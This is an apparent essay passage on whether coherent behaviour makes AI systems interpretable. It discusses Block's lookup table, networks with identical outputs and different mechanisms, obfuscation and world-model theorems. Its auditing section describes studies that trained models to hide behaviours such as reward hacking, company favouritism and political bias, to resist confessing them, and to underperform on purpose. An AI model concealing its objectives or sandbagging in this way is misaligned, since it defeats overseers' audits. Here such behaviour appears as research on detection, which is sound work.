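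2. In principle, a large team could list all those in which one party's replies are sensible.
3. A machine could search the list for a conversation that begins with the words typed so far, then type the next line. It would reply sensibly whatever the questioner said.
4. The machine does not reason about anything.
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which for Block means having thought or reason.

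In a smaller version of the list, the questioner has ten possible sentences to choose from at each turn and the conversation lasts three turns. If the team writes one reply for every situation, it needs 10 replies for the first turn, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third, or 1,110 in all. Block suggests that the team might imagine how one particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would respond. The machine's replies would then show a consistent character for the whole hour.

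Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly but needs to know almost nothing about chess. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the machine look easier to expose than it is, because the man would fail against a single opponent, while the table can answer any question that fits into the hour.

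#### Other questions and longer conversations

Block's list has a reply for every question that someone could have asked, so the machine matches an intelligent speaker in its possible conversations as well as its actual one. This answers the natural objection that a machine with stored answers only replays a script, while real understanding shows in what a system would have said to other questions.

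A person could keep talking after the table's hour ran out, but Block answers that people also have limits, since they eventually die, and that a bigger table could match a conversation of any fixed length. An opponent might insist that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got tired. But that is a claim about the mechanisms people use to produce language, so an opponent who makes it concedes that behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter.

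*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of how it processes words. If so, a questioner might be able to expose this, for example by asking about recent news, since the team finished writing its replies before the conversation began. Block replies that ignorance of the news isn't stupidity. The team could give the machine the character of a castaway who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.

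The table and a real Aunt Bertha do differ in how they respond to internal changes. If Bertha came to believe that her brother had moved to Leeds, she would give different answers about his address, the train fare and her plans for Christmas. Changing one entry in the table would change one reply at one point in one conversation. To get the same effect, the programmers would have to rewrite every part of the table where her brother might come up. The interchange intervention can detect this kind of difference, but conversation can't.

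#### The size of the table

The other common reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block discusses an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) allows messages of up to 500 characters and arrives at a table with about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ entries. Block suggests that clever programming might reduce the size, but McDermott argues that no simple trick would make much difference, and that anything that did would amount to serious research on how people converse.

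Block's main answer is that his machine only has to be conceivable. If intelligence were the capacity to converse sensibly, one imaginary exception would refute the definition. That is a good answer to someone defending a definition, but it doesn't help with a real AI system, which has nowhere near enough memory for the table. A real system that can talk about anything for an hour must use a method that needs less memory. Its behaviour therefore tells us something about its internals, but only that it doesn't use the table.

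Someone might redefine intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this would exclude the table only by putting a condition on how the system works inside, so behaviour would no longer be enough to establish intelligence.

#### Where the table comes from

McDermott's own objection concerns the table's origin. He agrees that if actors made up all the replies, the machine would only be passing on their intelligence after a delay. But suppose cognitive scientists had a program that correctly modelled Aunt Bertha's mind. A second program could work out the first one's reply to every possible conversation and store the results in the table. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of the original program, and that people should credit it with whatever mental states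 they credit to the original.

It is hard to say whether Block is right about intelligence, because all the reasoning would take place before the conversation began. But his example still supports the part of his argument that matters for interpretability. The original program works out its replies from what it represents about Bertha's life, while the table looks up stored replies, yet both say the same things for an hour. An interpreter who claimed that both were working out their answers would be wrong about the table's mechanism, even if the table deserved to be called intelligent.

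The table also shows that a system can be easy to understand in one way and hard in another. Its procedure fits in one sentence and every entry is in plain English, so in that respect it is easier to understand than any neural network. Yet nobody could read more than a tiny part of it, and the most useful way to predict its next reply would be to treat it as Aunt Bertha, which has nothing to do with how it works.

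### Relying on a system without an explanation

Someone who just wants to use a system may not care how it works. Patients take drugs that have done well in trials even when pharmacologists don't know how they work. The philosopher Alex London has argued that tested accuracy can similarly justify using an AI system without an explanation. But the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued against using unexplained models for high-stakes decisions.

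The case for relying on accuracy is that it measures what users most need to know. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and a plausible explanation can't replace it. A false explanation may even do harm by making people trust a poor system.

The argument against treating predictable behaviour as enough is that average accuracy is little guide to any individual decision. For example, a bank's short decision tree might refuse a loan because a clerk recorded three missed payments for a customer who missed none. The customer can see which branch led to the refusal and have the record corrected. An unexplained model with the same overall accuracy would refuse the loan without showing the customer why.

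Both positions face a harder test when a system meets inputs unlike those in its trials. At the specialist eye centre, the retinal network did worse on patients with foveal disease (69.4 per cent) than on the others (85.4 per cent), and its overall accuracy there implies that about 42 or 43 per cent of the photographs came from patients with the disease. If a second clinic differed only in having one such patient in ten, the expected accuracy would be

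0.1 × 69.4 + 0.9 × 85.4 = 83.8 per cent.

If nine patients in ten had foveal disease, it would be 71 per cent. Testing was enough to find this weakness and make these predictions without anyone needing to understand the network, which supports London's side.

The calculation works only if testers have a figure for every relevant group. They have none for a disease that did not appear in the trial, and they may not know which differences from the trial would affect accuracy. For example, a different camera could ruin the network's accuracy while a different country had no effect. A correct account of the mechanism would help. If researchers knew that the network measured the shape of the fovea, they could expect errors with any disease that changes that shape, including one they had never tested.

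A readable model has this advantage from the start, but it still needs testing. A decision tree can also fail on unfamiliar patients, although it is easier to see which question caused the error. Sometimes, as in the retinal case, there may be no good readable model to choose.

Tested accuracy is a sound reason to use a system on cases like those in the test, as long as someone keeps checking the results. It is a much weaker reason when the cases may change and mistakes are serious. A readable model of similar accuracy is then the better choice, if one exists.

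### Auditing models that hide something

Untested inputs are most dangerous when they are the ones that trigger bad behaviour. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which they give a model a hidden behaviour and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave a language model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how a system is scored, and then trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective. Three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective. This is encouraging, but the count doesn't show how much their success depended on studying the model's behaviour and how much on studying its internals.

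AuditBench allows a more direct comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues made versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version praised the work of researchers at the AI company Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. Another slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third became sceptical of AI regulation when a user mentioned specific laws.

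The researchers used two methods to produce each behaviour. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model had shown it. At first, the models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They again used two methods, one of which also penalised examples of confession. Applying the four combinations of training to 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

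The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the target and write the general instructions the target received beforehand. In most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. This is a rough test of Chater's approach, since the investigator could ask follow-up questions and change its assumptions. The result is respectable given that the models had learned not to confess, but it is far from reliable, especially since the investigator had ten guesses.

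The most successful tools also relied on outputs, but they took the model out of its usual role. Text completion has the model continue a piece of writing instead of answering a user, user sampling has it write what the user might say next, and prefilling lets the investigator choose the first words of its answer. These tools helped only when another model suggested a wide range of prompts for them.

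| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None (conversation only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with suggested prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with suggested prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with suggested prompts | 51.6% |
| Records of an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling worked particularly well on the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. When the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies. With user sampling, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that used internal activations helped.

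Internal tools did better in other cases. Conversation exposed the model that was sceptical of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs when it had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features raised this to 8, and one that describes activations in words raised it to 14. Text completion and prefilling with suggested prompts each reached 15.

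Across all models with that combination of training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made little difference when the models had learned from conversations instead. With the stronger training against confession, the tools did slightly worse than conversation alone.

These results favour studying behaviour, but they don't show that internal evidence is useless. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the target cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The feature tool pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator might have used the clue better.

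Internal evidence mattered more in other audits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which auditors with access only to behaviour could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also cite work in which an AI investigator compared a model's activations before and after extra training, and identified the subject of that training significantly more accurately than investigators who could only prompt the model.

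*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also reports that internal methods recovered secrets that models did not state, and consistently outperformed a baseline that used only inputs and outputs. But these methods are limited because a model asked directly for its secret can refuse without retrieving it, so on many runs the activations contain no trace of the secret.

The audits also test only whether investigators can find hidden behaviours. In AuditBench, an investigator succeeds by describing what the target does, such as praising one company's staff. It doesn't have to explain how the target recognises those staff or why recognising them leads it to praise them.

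### Interpretation without mechanism

Chalmers's terms help to clarify what the defender of coherence has shown. He distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which explains a system from its inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which explains it from its internal workings. He also imagines a "thought log" that would record an AI system's beliefs and goals as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, the belief that a certain queen move has an 80 per cent chance of achieving it, and the resulting intention to make that move.

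Consistent behaviour can justify attributing a goal to an AI system. If a chess program consistently finds strong moves against many opponents, we can reasonably say that it aims to win and use this to predict its play. This description remains open to revision, because the program might play differently against an untested opponent. But it counts as understanding in an ordinary sense, and it is enough for many purposes.

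Chalmers treats a record of the mechanisms behind each belief or goal as an extension of the log of those beliefs and goals, and coherent behaviour does not provide that record. The log can list "aims to win" both for a program that examines thousands of possible continuations and for one that recalls the right move from a stored list. Someone who thinks predictable behaviour is enough can call both programs interpretable only by dropping the requirement to explain how they choose their moves, and that requirement is what makes neural networks hard to interpret.

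## How identical behaviour can come from different mechanisms

Block's table counts against the uniqueness premise, which says that a system's behaviour determines its internal organisation. Nobody could build the table, but networks of a practical size can also behave identically and work differently, so the premise is false even if it is limited to such networks. Some of the best-known evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

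### Changing the weights without changing the outputs

Suppose a theatre uses a tiny network to handle group bookings. It takes the number of adults and the number of children, and gives the total price and the number of seats. Adults pay £10 and children £5. The network has two layers and no extra steps between them, so it computes

y = W₂W₁x,

where x holds the two inputs, W₁ and W₂ are matrices (tables of weights), and the hidden activations are h = W₁x. Using a semicolon to separate the rows of a matrix, the weights are

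W₁ = (1, 0; 0, 1) and W₂ = (10, 5; 1, 1).

The first hidden unit holds the number of adults and the second holds the number of children. For two adults and three children, h is (2, 3), the price is 10 × 2 + 5 × 3 = £35, and the group needs 5 seats.

Now take any matrix A whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace W₁ by AW₁ and W₂ by W₂A⁻¹. The hidden activations change from h to Ah, but the output is

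(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

because A⁻¹ and A cancel. With A = (1, 1; 0, 5), for example, the new second layer is (10, −1; 1, 0). The first hidden unit now holds the number of people and the second holds the children's discount in pounds. For the same group, h is (5, 15) and the price is 10 × 5 − 15 = £35. The two networks agree on every possible booking, yet both hidden activations differ whenever the group includes a child.

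A third network comes from A = (0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6), which rotates the activations. Its hidden units hold mixtures of adults and children that have no everyday name. All three networks give the same output for every booking, but an interchange intervention can distinguish them. The last column of the table shows the result of overwriting the second hidden unit with its value for a different group (three adults and one child).

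| Network | Hidden activations | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults and children | 2, 3 | £35, 5 seats | £25, 3 seats |
| People and discount | 5, 15 | £35, 5 seats | £45, 5 seats |
| Rotated | −1.2, 3.4 | £35, 5 seats | £30.60, 4.44 seats |

The three networks have different mechanisms if an account of the mechanism has to describe what each unit does, because the same swap has a different effect in each network. If the account only has to describe what information the hidden layer contains, the networks share one mechanism in three sets of coordinates. For example, the number of adults is still available in the second network, as the number of people minus a fifth of the discount, and a probe would find it.

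Most networks do have an extra step between layers, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and this rules out most choices of A. An engineer can still reorder the hidden units, or double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it, without affecting any output. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, call two settings of a network behaviourally equivalent if they give the same predictions. They prove that equivalent settings have the same error on any data, so no score based on predictions can rank one above the other. Reordering units does not make a network harder to interpret, since it only changes the labels.

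### Similarity and noise

Much larger changes are possible. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive every pair of weight matrices that lets a two-layer linear network fit its training data as well as possible. They then ask which of these solutions produce the same pattern of similarities between inputs. They measure the similarity of two inputs by multiplying the matching hidden activations and adding the results.

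In the first theatre network, the two groups have activations (2, 3) and (3, 1), so their similarity is 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9. It is also 9 in the rotated network, because rotation preserves this measure, but it is 95 in the network that stores people and discounts. A researcher who compared the networks by these similarities would therefore find a difference, even though all three behave identically.

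Braun and colleagues divide the solutions into four classes according to what each one keeps as small as possible, measured by a sum of squares:

| Class | What it minimises | Similarities between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing beyond training error | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The overall map, W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activations and second-layer weights | Fixed by the training data |
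| Minimum weight-norm | The weights of both layers | Fixed by the training data |

A network's hidden activations can be almost arbitrary even when its outputs stay the same. In one demonstration, the hidden activations for a set of items trace the outline of an elephant, while the network still places each item correctly in a hierarchy. A second demonstration used a network with a nonlinear step, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Reshaping its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants did not change the label it gave to any training image.

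The classes also differ in how well they tolerate noise. If the noise is in the inputs, the expected error depends only on the overall map W₂W₁. Least-squares solutions are then the best possible, but they can have almost any hidden activations. If the noise is in the weights, and the researchers scale it suitably for each layer, the expected error is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P,

where X holds the P training inputs, ‖ ‖² is the sum of squares, and c does not depend on the weights. Only minimum representation-norm solutions make this as small as possible.

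The theatre networks show why a robust network needs both small activations and small second-layer weights. Suppose the weight that converts the second hidden unit into a price is wrong by 0.1. For the group of five, the price changes by 0.1 × 3 = £0.30 in the first network and by 0.1 × 15 = £1.50 in the second. If the error is instead in the weight from children to that unit, the price changes by 0.1 × 3 × 5 = £1.50 in the first network and by 0.1 × 3 × 1 = £0.30 in the second.

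The uniqueness premise has some support. If a linear network's performance is as robust as possible to errors in its weights, the training data determine its pattern of similarities, though not what each unit does. Ordinary training may favour such solutions, because developers often penalise large weights. To test for this kind of robustness, users would have to disturb the weights. They learn nothing about it by checking that a system copes with noisy inputs, and good performance on new data doesn't establish it either.

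A probe that works on one network may fail on another that behaves identically. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on a network's hidden activations, then varied the weights without changing the network's outputs. The decoder's accuracy quickly fell.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The theatre networks are artificial, since someone has to choose A. Networks that learned different procedures during training would be a more convincing case. For a time the standard example was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add on a clock with 59 hours. They reported two algorithms, both of which begin by placing each number on a circle.

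The first is the Clock, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier. It adds angles. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 10 and 3 means adding 300 degrees and 90 degrees. The total is 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

The Pizza algorithm finds the point inside the circle that is halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is at 15 degrees. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it is on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the line through these two points, and every other answer has its own line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line is nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

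Each algorithm gives every candidate answer c a score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the Pizza's first factor shrinks as the two numbers move apart. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is 97 per cent of the way from the centre to the rim, while the midpoint of 10 and 3 is only 26 per cent of the way. For 1 and 7, which are directly opposite, it is exactly at the centre, where all the lines cross, and the method fails. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. One Pizza network got only 32.8 per cent of sums right when Zhong and colleagues limited it to a single circle and 91.4 per cent with three, but the complete network made no mistakes.

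The Clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention makes possible, whereas the Pizza algorithm needs little more than absolute values. When the researchers replaced normal attention with a constant, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in a network's scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. As they raised the strength of attention from zero across a series of networks, the preferred algorithm switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, although the networks on both sides of the switch were perfectly accurate.

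Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed this account in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network from the original study and examined whole groups of units together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in a group's inputs to the nonlinear step, and the plotted inputs formed the filled disc expected from the Pizza algorithm. They conclude that the two networks run the same algorithm. At least one difference between designs remains, because a network that received its two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a doughnut-shaped surface.

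McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reconcile the earlier accounts in another way, by describing the networks more abstractly. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Groups of units in the networks similarly narrow down the answer, each in its own way, until only the correct one has a high score. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general strategy.

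Modular addition is therefore no longer a clean counterexample to the uniqueness premise. But networks that the debate has mostly left aside may still be diverse. In the 2023 study, only 34.31 per cent of the perfectly accurate one-layer transformers passed a test for circular number layouts, as did about 6 to 12 per cent of the deeper ones. The test was strict, so some of the rejected networks may have had nearly circular layouts. Others arranged the numbers along lines or complicated curves, which the researchers did not explain. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of this task.

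Researchers disagreed about whether two networks used the same algorithm, even though each network does only 3,481 different sums and the researchers could inspect every weight. They disagreed partly about how detailed a description of an algorithm should be, which also affects whether a single network has only one correct description.

### An exact match

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this difficulty in *Same behavior, different mechanism* by building two systems whose outputs match exactly but whose wiring clearly differs. The first is a recurrent network, meaning that its units feed back into one another. It has four units, each either on or off. At every step, each unit reads the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units get this right 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time.

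The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is its state two steps later. After one step, unit 2 reflects the original states of units 1, 3 and 4, unit 3 reflects those of 1, 2 and 4, and unit 4 reflects those of 1, 2 and 3. Unit 1 then combines all three. The original states of units 2, 3 and 4 each enter this calculation twice and cancel, while the state of unit 1 enters three times and survives. Reliable units would thus reproduce the input perfectly. With these error rates, the output matches the input with probability

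(1 + 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70) / 2 = 0.578,

where each unit contributes twice its reliability minus one.

The second system is a chain in which unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2, each with 69.7 per cent reliability. Its output, unit 3, matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability

0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578.

The researchers measure the difference in organisation using integrated information (φ), which is how much of a system's influence on its own past and future states is lost when it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. This comparison doesn't depend on the contested theory of consciousness that identifies φ with experience.

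Input–output trials at this delay can't show which system produced the results, however many are run, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. The match is also narrower than the one between Block's table and Aunt Bertha, because it covers only one input, one output and one delay. He and colleagues prove that a chain-like network without feedback can match any recurrent network in their setting at any chosen delay, but a test at a different delay might tell the two apart.

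### Circuits in trained networks

The researchers then trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy, and the researchers looked for differences among them.

To find which units carried this information, the researchers made interchange interventions after the first three bits. Suppose the base string starts with 100, the source string starts with 110, and both end in 010. The base string contains two ones, so the correct answer is "even". If the units overwritten with their values from the source run carry the running result, the network will continue as if it had read 110 and answer "odd". The circuit size is the smallest number of units for which this works more than 90 per cent of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three,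 and one had a size of four.

The researchers ran a similar experiment on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and on five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The answer is "Anna", but changing the second "Tom" to "Anna" makes it "Tom". The researchers replaced the outputs of some attention heads with their outputs on the other version of the sentence and checked whether the model's preference switched.

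| Model | Accuracy on the task | Success with best pair of heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small differs greatly from the others, since its best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time. The differences among the five seed models are easy to overstate. All five need two heads at the 90 per cent threshold, and some need more at 95 per cent only because their best pairs fall a few points short. In four of the five, the pair is one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10. The head numbers differ between models, but the order of heads within a layer is as arbitrary as the order of hidden units.

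Circuit size can also jump when little has changed inside the network. In one recurrent network, circuit size fell from four to three between two stages of training as the best set of three units crossed the threshold, while accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. So a difference of one in circuit size is poor evidence of a different algorithm. The experiments still show that accuracy doesn't determine how widely a network spreads the information it uses.

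### What it costs to establish a mechanism

If behaviour can't settle which mechanism a system has, a researcher needs to know which experiments can, and how many. He and colleagues answer with a quantity they call information distance. Let θ be the true mechanism, and let θ′ stand for any mechanism that would make a claim false. Then

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ)‖Pₐ(θ′)) ],

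where wₐ is the share of trials spent on experiment a, Pₐ gives the probabilities of its results, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the set of false cases may only approach.) D* measures how much an average trial reveals against the most deceptive false alternative, when the researcher has chosen the best mix of experiments.

If D* is zero, no amount of data of that kind can establish the claim. This is the situation of someone who sees only the outputs of the recurrent network and the chain. If D* is positive, the claim is provable, and a method that is sure to establish it eventually needs on average at least

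log(1/α) / D*

trials, where α is the accepted risk of endorsing a false claim.

Testing the claim that some pair of heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of error, takes at least about 180 trials if the best pair really succeeds 95 per cent of the time (D* = 0.0167), and about 5,200 if it succeeds 91 per cent of the time (D* = 0.00057). The minimum number of trials rises roughly with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold. When researchers used an informal check instead, testing every candidate on 100 prompts and accepting the claim if one passed, they endorsed claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time.

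He and colleagues applied their method to seven instruction-tuned language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each test, the researchers recorded the claim, such as "at most three heads are enough", and predicted how many interventions the test would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and 89 per cent of the counts fell within the predicted range. Every certified set of heads also passed the threshold on fresh examples.

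The success rate is high partly because the researchers registered claims that a pilot study had suggested were true. A certificate shows only that certain heads are enough to carry the answer at the last word of a prompt, not how they or the earlier layers work it out. Still, some certified differences are exact. Three models from one family recall capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs two heads, while the smaller and larger models each need three.

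### Underdetermination and opacity

These results show that the uniqueness premise doesn't hold in general, but none of the systems is hard to interpret. The ticket network that charges everyone £10 and then subtracts a discount is as easy to explain as the one that prices adults and children separately. Zhong and colleagues describe the Pizza algorithm as less intuitive than the Clock but still comprehensible. The recurrent network and the chain can each be described briefly.

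Behaviour underdetermines a system's mechanism when several mechanisms could produce it. This is a different problem from opacity, which means that people can't correctly explain the mechanism the system has, and it needs a different remedy. One internal recording can show whether a system is the recurrent network or the chain, but it wouldn't help someone who couldn't understand either of them.

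A system can also be opaque when its mechanism is not underdetermined. The retinal network's weights specify exactly the arithmetic that turns a photograph into a label, but not in a form that anyone can follow. The existence of other networks with the same outputs would not make this one harder to understand.

To refute the claim that coherent behaviour makes a system interpretable, we therefore need a different kind of counterexample, in which two systems behave identically but people can interpret only one of them in practice.

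### Programs that resist reading

In cryptography, obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but hides how it works or what it contains. A password check is the simplest case. One program stores the password s and accepts an input x if x = s. Another stores only f(s) and accepts x if f(x) = f(s). Here f is a one-way permutation, which gives a different output for every input, so both programs accept only s. It is also easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so the second program hides s.

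Both programs accept the same single input and reject all others. A reader can see that input in the first program, but finding it from the second would require reversing f, which by assumption no practical computation can do, except with a negligible chance of success. The proof also assumes that the password is a random choice from far too many possibilities to try. Cryptographers widely believe that one-way permutations exist, but nobody has proved it.

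A reader can easily describe the second program's steps but can't discover which input it accepts, the most important fact about its behaviour. Better interpretability tools would help only if they could also break the cryptography.

In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can rewrite every program so that its text reveals nothing beyond what someone could learn by running it. They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. A method achieves this if, for any two programs of the same size that always give the same outputs, no practical test can tell which one a rewritten program came from. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed that this is possible for programs in general, assuming that several well-studied mathematical problems are hard enough.

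This weaker kind of hiding need not make a program for a small task unreadable. The match and mismatch algorithms for comparing two bits have only four possible inputs, so one could rewrite both as the same four-row table. The table contains no trace of either algorithm, but anyone can read it. A full table is impractical for larger tasks. For those, the general guarantee is that a rewritten program reveals essentially no more than any other program of the same size and behaviour would. If one of those other programs is unreadable, the rewritten program is too.

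The two password programs never give different answers, so they would get identical scores on any test of behavioural coherence. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, coherent behaviour therefore can't guarantee that a reader with practical tools can tell what a program responds to. This shows only that such programs can exist. People obfuscate programs deliberately, general methods for doing so make them far larger and slower, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces networks of this kind.

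## What competent behaviour requires inside the system

Behaviour doesn't determine a system's mechanism, but it can limit what the mechanism could be. As a simple example, no real system could be using Block's table, because none has enough memory to store it. Several researchers have tried to prove the more useful claim that a system that acts competently in an environment must contain a model of that environment. If this is true, an interpreter would know in advance that there is a model to find.

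### The good regulator theorem

The classic result of this kind comes from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The title suggests that every successful thermostat contains a model of its room.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with one fixed action. The theorem counts this assignment of actions to states as a model, even if the action is the same for every state. Suppose a regulator has to keep the water in a rain tank at a steady level. A drain that has rusted open does this perfectly if it keeps the tank empty in all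 weather, so by this standard it is also a model of the weather. The objection is convincing, because nobody could use the drain to predict the weather.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, which is enough to simulate the environment. They prove that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, its choices must encode such a model, however its developers built or trained it.

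The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent always sees the current state. It also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, with fixed probabilities, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

Each goal given to the agent is a sequence of steps in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must always make the same choice given the same goal and history. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The failure rate δ is 0 for a perfect agent and 1 for an agent with no guaranteed competence.

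#### A lamp with a faulty switch

A lamp that is either off or on makes a small enough environment to work through by hand. The agent can press the switch or wait. Pressing turns the lamp on 70 per cent of the time when it is off, and usually turns it off when it is on. A researcher who doesn't know the 70 per cent figure can discover it by giving the agent a goal with two ways to succeed:

- Press first. Then press the switch on ten occasions when the lamp is off, and have it come on at most k times.
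- Wait first. Then press the switch on ten occasions when the lamp is off, and have it come on more than k times.

The first action commits the agent to one option and doesn't count as one of the ten attempts. After that, the agent can only repeat the attempt, turning the lamp off in between, so its only real decision is which bet to take.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
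|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Wait |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Wait |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Press |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Press |

A perfect agent waits when k is 6 or less and presses when k is 7 or more. The researcher sees only these first actions, divides the switching point by the number of attempts, and gets 7/10 = 0.7. This matches the true probability exactly only by luck, because a true probability of 0.68 or 0.72 would produce the same switch. The researcher completes the model with three similar sets of questions, one about waiting when the lamp is off and one about each of the two actions when it is on. A two-state environment needs only these four probabilities, since each one also determines the chance of ending in the other state.

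An imperfect agent's choices allow only a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the agent may take any bet at least half as good as the better one. It could press at k = 6, because 35 is more than half of 65, or still wait at k = 7, because 38 is more than half of 62. Its switch could come anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, so the estimate could range from 0.6 to 0.8.

#### How the error shrinks

In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate, then

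|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt takes two steps and the first action adds one more, so ten attempts make a goal of 21 steps. For the lamp, the formula gives these limits:

| Attempts | Steps (n) | Largest error, δ = 0 | Largest error, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

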